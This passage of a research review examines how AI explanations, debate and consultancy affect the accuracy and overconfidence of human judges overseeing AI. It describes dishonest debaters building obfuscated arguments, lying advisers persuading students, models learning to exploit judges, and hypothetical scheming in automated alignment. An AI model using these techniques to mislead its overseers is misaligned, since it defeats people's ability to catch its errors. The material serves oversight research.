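With the other draft's figures, the benefit is about 1.9 points. If explanations still raised accuracy by 6.3 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when the AI was wrong, they would raise average accuracy for any AI that was right more than 44% of the time. This is a good reason to give explanations to someone who wants the best treatment on average, but it is much less reassuring for a judge, whose main purpose is to catch the AI's mistakes.

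The students were also more certain when wrong recommendations came with explanations. Their average certainty rose from 0.840 to 0.886, where 1 is complete certainty. They were already very sure without an explanation, so most of their misplaced certainty in these cases had other causes.

Half of the students saw probabilities, such as 70% for one drug and 30% for another, instead of a single recommendation. Explanations of wrong advice lowered accuracy by 6.6 points in this format, compared with 3.1 points for single recommendations. Khanna and colleagues suggest that a probability leaves students unsure and that the explanation then persuades them, sometimes of the wrong answer. Steyvers and colleagues found that expressions of doubt helped, but in their study the doubt came at the start of the explanation and matched the model's internal confidence.

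Other medical studies have also found that explanations of wrong answers do harm, but their results differ on how much explanations of right answers help. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial with 111 beginning medical students. Misleading explanations significantly reduced the students' diagnostic accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation. Students who had read misleading explanations were not reliably more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones.

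Even a correct explanation can mislead, as the bathtub example showed. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), 85 doctors and medical students each examined 80 chest X-rays with an AI system that sometimes gave wrong answers and sometimes wrong explanations. Explanations in words led them to rely on the system too much. Correct explanations helped when the system's answer was right, but made participants more likely to agree with wrong answers.

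Experience seems to give people some protection against wrong AI answers. Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* describes an experiment by Orson Xu, Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues on diagnosing skin conditions from pictures. People without medical training judged whether moles were cancerous. AI assistance made them more accurate, mainly because they deferred to a system that was usually right. They deferred most when a language model explained the prediction, and were then more confident in their wrong answers. Primary care doctors usually noticed when the AI was wrong, and did best when they saw its prediction without an explanation. Xu suggests that doctors check the AI's prediction against a diagnosis they already have in mind, while laypeople use its explanation to form one.

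The two groups had different tasks, and the doctors' was harder, so expertise may not account for the whole difference. Khanna and colleagues' results seem to point the other way. When the AI was wrong, explanations did the most damage to competent students who were suitably unsure of themselves, lowering their accuracy by 12.4 points. Less competent but overconfident students gained the most overall. These findings are compatible if knowledge protects people only when they know enough to commit to an answer. Competent but unsure students would often have chosen the right drug alone, so bad advice can lower their accuracy more.

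### Explanations that readers can check

Some explanations do help people catch errors. In three experiments, Cohen, Feng and Bloch compared visual puzzles with deductive logic problems from the LSAT, the admission test for US law schools. In the puzzles, called Raven's matrices, people have to find the shape that completes a pattern. The researchers revealed the AI's prediction and explanation in stages, which let them separate the effects of the two.

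In the visual puzzles, explanations from a language model made people more confident but no more accurate than the prediction alone, and much less likely to recover when the AI was wrong. People did better when they saw the probabilities the model assigned to its predictions, and also when the system handled only the puzzles it was confident about and left the rest to them. In the logic problems, the model's explanations led to the highest accuracy and the best recovery from errors, ahead of both probabilities and explanations written by human experts.

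Cohen and colleagues use the term "Persuasion Paradox" for cases where explanations increase confidence and reliance without reliably increasing accuracy. Their logic results are an exception, which they attribute to the task being verbal rather than visual. This is probably because a logic problem is already in words, so readers can compare each step of the explanation with the text of the problem. Readers of an explanation about shapes have to translate each sentence back into the picture, and may accept it without checking. If so, whether an explanation improves accuracy depends on how much easier it is to check the explanation than to solve the problem.

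In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Sunnie Kim and colleagues studied two features of an answer that might help readers check it: explanations and sources. They first had people think aloud while using a language model, and found that both features, as well as inconsistencies within explanations, affected how far people relied on it. In a later experiment, explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, including wrong ones, but people relied less on wrong answers when the explanation was inconsistent. Links to sources increased reliance on right answers and reduced it on wrong ones.

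Readers can notice an inconsistency without knowing the subject. If an explanation says one river is longer than another and then gives lengths that show the reverse, any careful reader can see that something is wrong. But judges can't rely on this, because a wrong explanation can be consistent, as the video about stored force was. Sources help by letting readers compare the answer with something the model didn't write. Readers can do this for general-knowledge questions, but there may be no source to check when an AI system has produced a new proof or a large program.

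### An adviser that is always wrong

People could also catch errors by tracking how often an adviser has been wrong, but only if they can tell when it is wrong. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, students learned the right answer after every conversation. The second experiment was the same but without this feedback. On the fifth question, an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row persuaded 89% of the students who disagreed with it, compared with 90% for an adviser that had been right four times.

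The students were slightly suspicious of the wrong adviser. When asked afterwards how often their adviser had said something incorrect, they rated the wrong adviser 4.0 on a seven-point scale and the right one 3.0. This suspicion was not enough to change their answers on the fifth question.

The students had felt very unsure about that question, so they had little reason to resist. The third experiment, which used the one-line hints, was a harder test because the adviser argued against correct answers that students had felt sure of. The researchers also randomly assigned its 420 students to receive feedback or not. The table shows the share who switched to the wrong answer.

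| | Adviser right on the first four questions | Adviser wrong on the first four questions |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| One-line hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| One-line hint, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

With feedback, students learned to discount the bad adviser, though it still persuaded a fifth of them to give up a correct answer. Without feedback, the adviser's record made no significant difference. Most judges of difficult AI work get no such feedback, since they would not need to judge the work if someone could tell them the right answer.

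Students' prior knowledge also mattered. In the first conversation, students discussed a question they had felt sure about with an adviser they knew nothing about. Across the first two experiments, advisers who disagreed with the student in this conversation succeeded 84% of the time when they argued for the truth and 57% of the time when they argued for a falsehood. On the questions students had been least sure about, advisers succeeded no more often when they argued for the truth. Students could apparently detect some bad arguments when they knew something about the subject, but almost none when they didn't.

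These advisers were more dangerous than an ordinary chatbot because they were told to persuade and allowed to lie. But the students typically spent only about a minute on each conversation, and their instructions had warned them that the adviser might be wrong. In a fourth experiment, human advisers persuaded people 65% of the time, compared with 83% for the model.

### What higher confidence says about understanding

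People's confidence in their verdicts can rise for several reasons, so the higher confidence in these results doesn't by itself show that explanations mislead people by making them feel that they understand.

An explanation may have given people good reasons to be confident, as seems to have happened with the logic problems. It may also have made them trust the adviser more. Before each recommendation, Khanna and colleagues asked students to predict how much more concentrated their points would be after they had seen it. Students who were going to receive an explanation predicted a change about 3 percentage points larger. They had not yet read the explanation and so could not have misunderstood it, which means that at least part of its influence came from what they expected of the AI.

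The effect of length could work in the same way. A reader may treat a long answer as a sign that the model knows the subject. In the skin study, laypeople found vague or generic explanations more convincing. Such explanations give readers little to understand, but readers could still defer to them or come away with a vague sense of having understood.

The exam study comes closest to connecting judges' verdicts with their sense of understanding, because judges also reported whether the explanation had helped. When they said a reasoning trace had helped, they had accepted the answer 87% of the time, and 56% of their verdicts were correct. When they said it hadn't, they had accepted the answer 36% of the time, and 67% of their verdicts were correct.

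These figures are what one would expect if a feeling of understanding made people accept answers uncritically, but people gave their verdict before they answered the question about understanding. Someone who had just accepted an answer may have been inclined to call the reasoning helpful, whatever had persuaded them. The accuracy pattern also reversed for the other explanations that argued about the answer. Verdicts were more accurate when people found these explanations helpful than when they didn't (60% vs. 50% for one-sided explanations and 64% vs. 51% for two-sided ones).

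The question was also about understanding the model, not the chemistry or calculus. Palod and colleagues did not then give participants a new problem that used the same ideas. A participant who confidently accepted a wrong answer might have believed they could now solve such problems, or might have had no idea how to solve them and assumed the AI could.

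## Theoretical arguments about overconfident judges in oversight

In most of the experiments so far, people had to give a verdict on every answer they saw. People who oversee AI systems usually have more options. They can choose when to stop reading, ask the system a question, decline to judge, or pass the answer to an expert, and whoever collects their verdicts can weight some more heavily than others. All of these decisions depend partly on how well judges think they understand. Smooth explanations could therefore let more errors through by making judges feel they understand more, even if judges stayed just as good at spotting errors.

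### Fewer calls to the expert

Suppose an AI system produces 100 flawed outputs. A judge feels unsure about 40 of them and escalates these to an expert, who always finds the flaw. The judge decides on the other 60 alone and misses the flaw in 40% of them, so 24 flaws go undetected. When the system starts adding smooth explanations, the judge feels unsure about only 10 outputs, decides on the other 90 alone and still misses the flaw in 40% of them, so 36 go undetected.

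The judge's skill has not changed. An experiment that required a verdict on every output would find a miss rate of 40% with and without explanations, and might conclude that they do no harm. To make up for the lost escalations, the explanations would have to cut the miss rate to about 27%. More generally,

extra errors = drop in escalations × (judge's miss rate − expert's miss rate)

If the expert misses 20% of flaws, the loss is 6 outputs instead of 12. An expert who finds the explanation as convincing as the judge did adds nothing. The formula also assumes that the judge's doubts are unrelated to which flaws are hard to see. If the judge would miss 60% of the 30 outputs they no longer escalate, 42 slip through in total.

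Escalating less is not always a mistake, because experts are expensive. The best rule is to escalate when the chance of being right is below

1 − (cost of escalating / cost of a mistake)

If a mistake is four times as bad as an escalation, a judge should escalate to an expert whenever their chance of being right is below 75%. A judge who is right 65% of the time but feels 85% sure will go ahead when they should have escalated. *Act or Escalate?* (2026), which applies this rule to language models, found that the models' estimates of their own accuracy were largely independent of their thresholds for escalating. Some were overconfident but cautious. If people are similar, we can't tell how overconfident a judge is from how often they escalate.

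The drop from 40 to 10 is only an illustration. The studies of easy texts have conflicting results on whether such texts make people any less interested in consulting an expert.

### When to stop checking

In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) ask when a person can safely accept an argument they could not have produced. In their protocol, the person chooses details to check, and each passed check adds evidence. The person accepts the claim once the evidence reaches a threshold fixed in advance, and rejects it if any check fails. Questions that only ask for clarification don't count as evidence, so the person can't accept a claim just because the argument has come to feel clear.

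One example is an organizer who checks a conference schedule for conflicts. The schedule has to meet hundreds of requirements, and a bad schedule breaks at least 10% of them. A bad schedule passes one random check up to 90% of the time, but passes 29 in a row less than 5% of the time. An organizer who stops after 10 checks because everything looks fine could accept a bad schedule 35% of the time. More checks also make it more likely that the organizer will reject a good schedule by mistake. An organizer who misreads 1% of correct entries would reject a perfect schedule about a quarter of the time over 29 checks.

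These guarantees depend on knowing how often checkers make mistakes. If the organizer misses a fifth of the broken requirements, the chance of accepting a bad schedule after 29 checks rises to 9%. Zhang and colleagues take such error rates as given. An organizer who estimated the rate from their own sense of how careful they were could easily set it too low.

### How much a verdict counts

Developers could also give more weight to confident verdicts when they train a model. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, lists this as an open question in its research agenda. If judges make mistakes independently, the best weight for a judge who is right with probability p is

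weight = ln(p / (1 − p))

A judge who is right 95% of the time gets a weight of 2.94, and a judge who is right 70% of the time gets 0.85. The 95% judge therefore outvotes three 70% judges, whose weights total 2.54. But suppose the first judge feels 95% sure and is right only 60% of the time. The weighted vote is then right 60% of the time, while a simple majority of the other three would be right 78% of the time.

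Weighting judgments by confidence could do harm even if smooth explanations made every judge more confident by the same amount, because the model would learn more from outputs with smooth explanations than from outputs with clumsy ones. UK AISI also suggests giving less weight to raters whose confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy. That would reduce the problem, but developers need cases with known answers to identify those raters.

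### Why debate depends on the judge

Debate is supposed to let people judge answers they could not have evaluated alone. The talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* describes the hope that every answer people rely on leads back to a point where "the human fully understood why that answer is correct". Judges may find it hard to tell whether they have reached that point or only feel that they have understood.

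Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, argued that whether debate works depends partly on people, and that researchers could start to study this through experiments with human debaters and judges. They hypothesized that if both debaters give the arguments most convincing to a human, the answers will be true and useful.

The judge has to follow the arguments but doesn't have to think of them. In an example from "AI Safety via Debate", one debater recommends a vacation in Bali. The other objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and the first replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge can see that the reply answers the objection, even if they had thought of neither.

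Irving and Askell describe debate as an amplifier because debaters learn which arguments win. Judges who give up a bias once someone points it out will hear fewer arguments that appeal to it, while judges who like to hear their bias confirmed will hear more. Debate might therefore improve the judgments of people above some threshold of ability and worsen those of people below it. Irving and Askell call this an intuition and say it is unclear whether people are above the threshold. If they are right, a judge's willingness to reconsider matters as much as knowledge, and someone who feels that they already understand has less reason to reconsider.

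In one of their informal trials, two experts in theoretical computer science debated whether two classes of problems are probably the same, with a layperson as the judge. The judge misunderstood the question and picked the liar. The honest debater didn't know what the judge was thinking, so never corrected this easy mistake. In a later debate about quantum computers, the researchers let the judge ask questions throughout, and everyone who judged it picked the honest debater.

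The two debates were about different questions, so comparing them can't establish that letting the judge ask questions was the remedy. The judge in the later debate asked what a "qbit" was, which is easy to ask because an unfamiliar word stands out. A judge who misreads the debate question without noticing wouldn't know to ask about it.

### The human as an oracle

Theorists have worked out mathematically when debate should succeed. They usually treat the human judge as an oracle, a black box that answers questions with yes or no. The aim is to reach the right answer with as few questions to the oracle as possible, to save human time. Zhang and colleagues point out that these models define the human's answers as correct. Such an oracle can't be overconfident, because it reports no confidence and its answers can't be wrong.

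Real judges make mistakes, so a safety argument must specify which mistakes the protocol can tolerate. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what a developer would need to show to argue that an AI research agent trained by debate is safe. They compare debate with an imaginary process that follows every argument and counterargument to its end and has a simulated human judge assess each one. Nobody could run this process in practice, but a good debate should reach the same result by following a single path. If the judges would be wrong at the ends of the paths, a perfect debate reproduces their error.

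Buhl and colleagues argue that random errors should cancel out over the course of training, so that only systematic errors are a concern. For example, if 25 judges are each right 60% of the time and make mistakes independently, their majority is right about 85% of the time. If something misleads them all, so that each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 15% of the time, and adding more judges lowers that figure further.

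*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an AI system called Alice claims that most published papers support some assumption, and lists two thirds of them as supporting it. If at most half really do, at least a quarter of the papers on her list don't belong there. A second system, Bob, can spot-check the list by picking papers at random. Each pick has at least a 25% chance of exposing her, and ten picks have at least a 94% chance.

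Now suppose a human does the checking and misses the problem in 40% of bad papers, at random. Ten picks expose Alice 80% of the time, and 20 picks 96%. But if the bad papers are all written so clearly that the judge never sees what is wrong with them, no number of picks will expose her.

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, design protocols that need only one AI system, provided that the result would still hold if a small share of the oracle's answers were wrong. They suggest making tasks more robust by rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) makes the same assumption about robustness. This redundancy works well against slips and misreadings. Rephrasing might also remove some of the smoothness, but a majority vote won't help much if everyone has read the same misleading explanation.

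People's overestimates of their own understanding seem to be largely systematic. The wrong physics video, for instance, made students more likely on average to choose misconceptions. Such effects vary in strength from person to person but mostly go in the same direction, so averaging over many judges would not remove them.

A dishonest debater could exploit a judge's errors even if they are rare. The debaters' arguments determine what the judge has to decide, so a judge who is wrong on only 1% of ordinary questions could be wrong nearly every time if the debater can steer each debate to a question in that 1%. The debater needs no theory of human psychology to do this, because training rewards whichever arguments win.

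Buhl and colleagues suggest letting debaters block types of claims that people are likely to get systematically wrong. In one version of such a rule, one debater, Bob, names a class of questions on which he distrusts the judge and may replace the judge's answers to them with his own. The class can cover only a small share of all questions, say 1%, so that he can't overrule the judge on everything. The other debater, Alice, can then win only with an argument that would survive errors on any such class. The rule doesn't require judges to know their own weak spots, which is useful when they wrongly think they understand something.

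It does require deciding which questions the 1% refers to. If it means 1% of everyday questions, Bob could block everything relevant to a specialized topic, and Alice would lose even when she was right. If it means 1% of the questions that come up in debates, that set of questions changes as the debaters learn. It is also hard to measure how often judges are wrong about questions without an answer key.

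### Flaws that neither debater can find

Debate can fail even when judges understand every step they read. *Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, describes experiments from around 2020 in which people debated physics problems in front of human judges. Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument that both debaters knew was wrong, but in which neither could find the flaw. They call such arguments obfuscated.

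Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration uses a very large number that mathematicians have proved is not prime, although nobody knows its factors. The dishonest debater claims that it is prime because it has no factor below some value X and none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one of these statements is false but can't say which. A judge might see through this case, because the honest debater can explain that finding factors is much harder than proving that they exist. Barnes and Christiano found versions in physics that were harder to tell from honest arguments.

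A debater can build such an argument without knowing where the flaw will end up:

1. Take a sub-claim that would support the answer and that has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong.
2. Argue that the sub-claim is true, and that it implies the answer.
3. Defend each of these two statements in the same way, and repeat.

In the version for formal logic, the number of statements doubles every round, and exactly one of them is false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 statements. A judge who checks 20 of them at random has a 2% chance of finding the false one, and otherwise sees only correct statements.

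This judge may have understood each statement perfectly and been right to feel sure of it, but would be wrong to conclude that the whole argument is sound. Someone who is 99% sure of each of 100 independent steps should be only 37% sure that all of them hold. Remembering this doesn't help the judge much, because honest arguments can also be long and depend on every step. In the honest physics arguments, the judge often needed to be at least 99% sure of a single step, which Barnes and Christiano think is probably unreasonable. Better calibration alone doesn't solve the problem, because an overconfident judge who becomes cautious goes from accepting both kinds of argument to rejecting both.

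Li and colleagues address this problem by restricting what debaters may argue. If Alice says that 50 of 99 papers support her claim, a single error overturns the majority, so Bob would have to check all 50. Under their rules, Alice loses if Bob shows that her argument is too sensitive to small errors. An argument that needs all of its 1,024 statements to be true fails this test. They prove that honesty is then each debater's best strategy, whatever the other does.

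The restriction also excludes true conclusions that have only fragile arguments for them. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better on these problems while treating human judgment as a black box. To do better, theorists would have to use some knowledge of how people judge. A judge's confidence might help if it reliably indicated where they were wrong.

### Errors that survive review

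In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis and colleagues consider a plan in which AI agents do much of the research on making their successors safe. People or agents then combine the results into an estimate of the probability that the next system is not scheming (pursuing a hidden goal). Bowkis and colleagues argue that this estimate could be convincing but badly wrong even if no agent tried to sabotage it.

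Training on human approval can make reviewers overconfident because it removes the errors they notice and leaves the others. Suppose a model makes 50 errors that reviewers catch 90% of the time and 50 that they catch 10% of the time, so that they catch half overall. If training eliminates exactly the errors they caught, 5 easy errors and 45 hard ones remain, and at the same rates reviewers catch only 9 of those 50, or 18%. Because they now find 9 errors instead of 50, they may reasonably think the work has become much more reliable. The number of errors has halved, but their checking has become a much worse guide to the errors that remain.

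The results may also share a weakness, so a reviewer could understand every paper and still put far too much trust in the conclusion. If ten papers each have an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. But if all ten rest on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, that chance is at least 10%.

Scientists often correct such mistakes through experiments, like those that undermined the belief that light travels through an invisible ether. Bowkis and colleagues fear that an error about the safety of a powerful AI system would be discovered only after people had started using it. They accept that many current errors are relatively easy to catch, so their argument is mainly a warning about future systems. It doesn't depend on reviewers overestimating their own understanding, although that would make the problem worse.

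Voudouris and colleagues name five bottlenecks in human supervision: biased judgment that shifts with context, disagreement over values, limited attention, limited ability to reason about what would have happened otherwise, and limited expertise for checking answers. Correcting overconfidence would remove none of these. It would help judges notice when they had reached the limits of their expertise or attention, but this is useful only if they have someone better to turn to. In the workshop proposal *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues add that people stop searching once an option seems good enough, and that researchers have rarely applied such findings to judgments of open-ended text.

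### An opponent, a comparison or an audit

A debate opponent has an incentive to attack an explanation that only seems clear. In the bathtub example, an opponent could win by pointing out that ice shrinks as it melts, and most readers would then see what the explanation had left out. This incentive is the best reason to think findings about one-sided explanations may not carry over to debate.

For debate to correct a judge's overconfidence, the opponent must be able to find the flaw, which obfuscated arguments prevent, and must know what the judge has misunderstood. The judge must also be willing to give up an explanation that felt clear. Debate must reward exposing confusion more than creating it, since the opponent of a true answer can try to make a sound explanation look doubtful. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a study with AI judges, warns that models trained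 by debate will learn to exploit the judge unless something, such as a word limit, restricts them.

Judges in a debate also only need to compare two arguments. Barnes and Christiano had their judges decide which answer was better, not whether a claim was true. If smooth prose makes both answers seem more convincing by the same amount, the comparison doesn't change. Under the equal-width bell curves described earlier, a judge who compares a right answer with a wrong one is correct with probability

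accuracy = Φ(d' / √2)

where Φ is the reverse of z and turns standard deviations back into proportions. Acceptance bias doesn't appear in the formula. The judge in the made-up table, with a d' of 0.99, would choose correctly 76% of the time both with and without explanations.

This assumes that both sides write equally smoothly. If smoother writing adds half a standard deviation to the apparent strength of the wrong answer, accuracy falls to 64%, and if it adds a full standard deviation, accuracy falls to chance. Debaters that are copies of one model probably write about equally well, but a true answer may be harder to explain simply. A judge also can't tell from a comparison whether the better answer is good enough to use, so someone still has to decide when to call an expert.

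Finally, developers can check judges' confidence against their record. If a judge who says "90% sure" is right in 70% of audited cases, developers can treat the next "90%" as 70%. They could use the corrected figures to weight judges' votes and decide when to escalate a case. This assumes that the audited cases resemble the ones the judge will face. Zhang and colleagues make this point about methods that calibrate AI evaluators on labeled data, and it applies equally to people. An old audit would make the reviewers whose catch rate fell from 50% to 18% look much better than they had become. Audits also need correct answers, which are scarcest for the tasks that are hardest to supervise.

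If smooth explanations make every output seem about equally clear, recalibration can't help a judge choose which ones to escalate. The judge's track record may show that they are wrong more often than they think, but not which outputs they are wrong about. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues found that using an AI rater's confidence to combine human and AI ratings in fact-checking worked better than relying on either alone. This bypasses the human's self-assessment, but it requires an AI rater whose confidence is lower when it is likely to be wrong and that doesn't share the blind spots of the system it checks.

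Developers could also send outputs to the expert at random. In the escalation example, sending a third of the 90 outputs that the judge no longer escalates would reduce the number of missed flaws from 36 back to 24. If the outputs the judge used to doubt were the harder cases, so that 42 flaws are now missed, the same audit would only reduce the number to 28. Since nobody knows in advance which outputs are flawed, the expert would have to read a third of all the outputs the judge feels sure about, including the correct ones.

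## Experiments with human judges in AI debate and consultancy

An opponent can correct a judge's overconfidence only if the judge notices when the opponent makes a valid objection. Since 2022, researchers have tested this by giving people questions they can't easily answer, showing them arguments for one answer or for both, and checking their verdicts against the correct answers. In several of these experiments, researchers also recorded how sure people were before and after seeing the arguments, so the results can show whether accuracy rises along with confidence.

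### Early debates about hidden stories

The early experiments used hard reading-comprehension questions about long stories. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns did not help people answer them. However, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, found that judges did better with debate than with consultancy. Their debaters had read the story, while the judges saw only the passages the debaters revealed, which averaged 3.5% of the text in debates between humans.

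They were also better calibrated. In human debates, the average gap between the probability judges stated at the end and their accuracy was 0.11, the smallest in any setting. Judges who were at least 90% sure were overconfident in every setting. Judges who were less sure were underconfident in human debates and overconfident in human consultancies.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found that human judges were up to 88% accurate when judging debates between AIs. Accuracy and calibration varied less from judge to judge in debates than in consultancies, mainly because judges differed widely in how they handled a consultant who was wrong. Judges were also slightly more confident in debates. The researchers had picked their 21 judges partly for the quality of their written explanations, so ordinary raters might do worse.

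Hiding a story from the judge is a convenient way to give debaters an advantage, but it makes the judge's task unusual, because one well-chosen passage can answer a question about a plot. The reader who believed that melting ice would make the bathtub overflow needed to understand an idea, not see a missing passage. Later studies used questions about science and medicine, on which judges often have their own opinions.

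### Contested claims about COVID-19

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 Americans with mainstream scientific views on COVID-19 and 34 skeptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and doubted vaccines and masks. Both groups judged claims such as "Pregnant women with coronavirus are at an increased risk of severe illness." GPT-4o argued for one assigned side or for both over three rounds, and could cite both reliable sources and misinformation. Judges could ask questions in each round. The study also included claims about climate change, but only AI models judged those.

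| Share of verdicts that were right | Debate, before → after | Consultancy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream judges | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Skeptical judges | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All judges | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points in both groups. Consultancy barely changed overall accuracy, but it substantially changed what judges were willing to accept. Rahman and colleagues list results separately for consultants who were right and those who were wrong, which lets readers calculate how often judges sided with each.

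| | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Judge agrees with a consultant who is right (H) | 62% | 84% |
| Judge agrees with a consultant who is wrong (F) | 39% | 63% |
| Discrimination (d') | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Acceptance bias (c) | −0.01 | −0.66 |

Consultants persuaded about as many judges when they were wrong as when they were right. Judges became much more willing to accept the consultant's answer, but hardly any better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Because the AI in consultancy is wrong half the time, the judges' extra right answers and extra wrong answers nearly cancel out in their average accuracy.

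By the same calculation, mainstream judges ended up siding with 71% of the wrong consultants and skeptics with 53%, while the two groups accepted similar shares of the right ones (86% and 82%). People who distrust official advice may also be slower to defer to a fluent adviser who cites studies. But the researchers' own test of whether debate and consultancy affected the two groups differently was not statistically significant, so the difference could be due to chance.

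To measure calibration, Rahman and colleagues used the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (stated probability of being right − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the judge was right and 0 if not. Lower scores are better, and a judge who always says 50% scores 0.25. Debate improved the score from 0.272 to 0.231, while consultancy, in which judges talk to a single adviser, worsened it from 0.266 to 0.335. Judges would have scored better after consultancy by always saying 50%. The exact values are doubtful, because someone who rated their confidence at 20 out of 100 probably meant that they were unsure, but the formula treats them as 80% certain of being wrong. This affects both protocols, though, so it is unlikely to explain why the scores moved in opposite directions.

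Judges were overconfident in both debate and consultancy, most of all when they were more than 80% sure. Consultancy strengthened mistaken beliefs more than debate did. Mainstream judges who were wrong both before and after a session became 20 points more confident with a consultant and 10 points more confident with two debaters.

The comparison favors debate in one respect, because the debate judges were more practiced and probably more careful. All 68 judges did consultancies first, and the researchers then chose 51 of them for the debates, preferring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The chosen judges started out only slightly more accurate, but careful people may get more out of any set of arguments.

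### Debate and consultancy on unfamiliar science

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) avoided practice effects by having each person judge only once. Their five experiments had 507 participants in total and covered ten scientific topics that most laypeople know little about.

A judge in the experiment on supersonic flight, for example, went through these steps.

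1. They said whether they believed that humans had built aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound.
2. They chose between two more specific statements. One was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which held back an existing market. The other was that it funded exploratory research and concluded that such flights were not viable.
3. They rated their confidence in this choice from 0 to 100.
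4. They read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, or questioned a single copy that argued for one of the statements.
5. They chose again and gave a new confidence rating.

| | Debate (92 judges) | Consultancy (80 judges) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, before → after | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |
| Mean confidence, before → after | 58.2 → 67.9 | 57.4 → 73.4 |
| Judges who gave up a right answer | 4 of 38 | 18 of 41 |
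| Judges who corrected a wrong answer | 19 of 54 | 16 of 39 |

The gain in accuracy after debate was statistically significant, and the small loss after consultancy was not. However, the debate group started 10 points behind the consultancy group. Fewer of its members held the correct general belief (51% vs. 60%). Among people with the wrong general belief, only 20% of the debate group began with the right specific answer, compared with 37.5% of the consultancy group. Guessing between two statements gives 50% accuracy on average, so the debate group's accuracy would probably have risen even if many of its members had just guessed again.

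Counting changes separately for judges who started right and judges who started wrong removes much of this problem. After a debate, 11% of the judges who had been right switched, compared with 35% of those who had been wrong. After a consultancy, the two rates were almost the same, at 44% and 41%. If the debate group had started at 51.3% accuracy and switched at the same rates, it would have gained about 12 points instead of 16. If the consultancy group had started at 41.3%, it would have gained about 6 points instead of losing 2.5. With equal starting points, debate's advantage in accuracy gained would have been between 10 and 14 points, rather than the 19 in the raw figures.

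That is still a considerable advantage, but the groups were small, and the simple difference in final accuracy, 9 points, has a standard error of nearly 8. The tasks also differed, since the debate judges read a finished transcript while the consultancy judges held a conversation. This is less of a concern because Khan and colleagues found no significant difference between reading and taking part. Carro and colleagues also wrote the statements themselves and did not have experts check them. At least one of the "true" statements, that 3D printing has made it possible to fabricate human organs, is debatable.

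The confidence ratings are the clearest evidence in these experiments that a one-sided argument can make judges surer without making them more accurate. After consultancy, mean confidence rose by 16 points while accuracy fell slightly. Debate also made judges more confident, but it raised their accuracy by more. With the same rough conversion as for the bathtub ratings, in which zero stands for 50%, overconfidence rose from about 27 to 38 points with consultancy and fell from about 38 to 26 with debate. If the ratings are read directly as percentages, overconfidence is smaller but changes in the same directions.

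In the debates, each side had three turns of at most 100 words, which was too little space for an obfuscated argument with hundreds of steps. The debaters also had not been trained to persuade this kind of judge, so the results provide little evidence about how judges would fare against a model that had learned their weaknesses.

### Using confidence to select and combine verdicts

Even if judges are overconfident on average, their confidence can still be useful to an overseer if their more confident verdicts are right more often. To test this, Carro and colleagues pooled judges who had read a debate, including some who went on to discuss it in groups, and measured accuracy at different confidence thresholds. Verdicts were right 61.3% of the time overall, 74.0% when confidence was at least 75, and 75.0% when it was at least 85.

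So the more confident verdicts were right more often. Verdicts at 85 or above made up 27.6% of the total, which means that the rest were right only about 56% of the time. If an overseer accepted the confident verdicts and sent all the others to an expert who never made mistakes, the number of wrong verdicts per 100 would fall from 39 to about 7, but the expert would have to handle 72 cases.

The remaining errors would come from judges who were very confident but still wrong a quarter of the time. Raising the confidence threshold from 75 to 85 improved accuracy by only one point, so raising it further might not help much. If a mistake is ten times as bad as an escalation, judges should escalate whenever they have less than a 90% chance of being right, so even the most confident group should have escalated its cases.

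Overseers can also use confidence to weight votes. After the experiments, Carro and colleagues formed 72 groups of three judges who had read the same debate. Under simple majority voting, 43.1% of the groups were right before the debate and 62.5% were right afterwards. When votes were weighted by the judges' confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, and the latter was the highest final accuracy of any arrangement with human judges. The gains from before to after the debate were statistically significant under both voting methods.

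Nearly all of the improvement came from the debate and the vote, and little came from weighting the votes by confidence. In a group of three, weighting changes the result only if one judge's vote counts for more than the other two combined. The difference between 62.5% and 65.3% is two groups out of 72, though it at least suggests that weighting did no harm here.

Discussion was less useful than voting. When judges discussed a debate in small groups, their mean confidence rose from 65.8 to 71.1, while their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%. People may take others' agreement as independent support, even when everyone has read the same transcript.

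### Checking a model that is usually right

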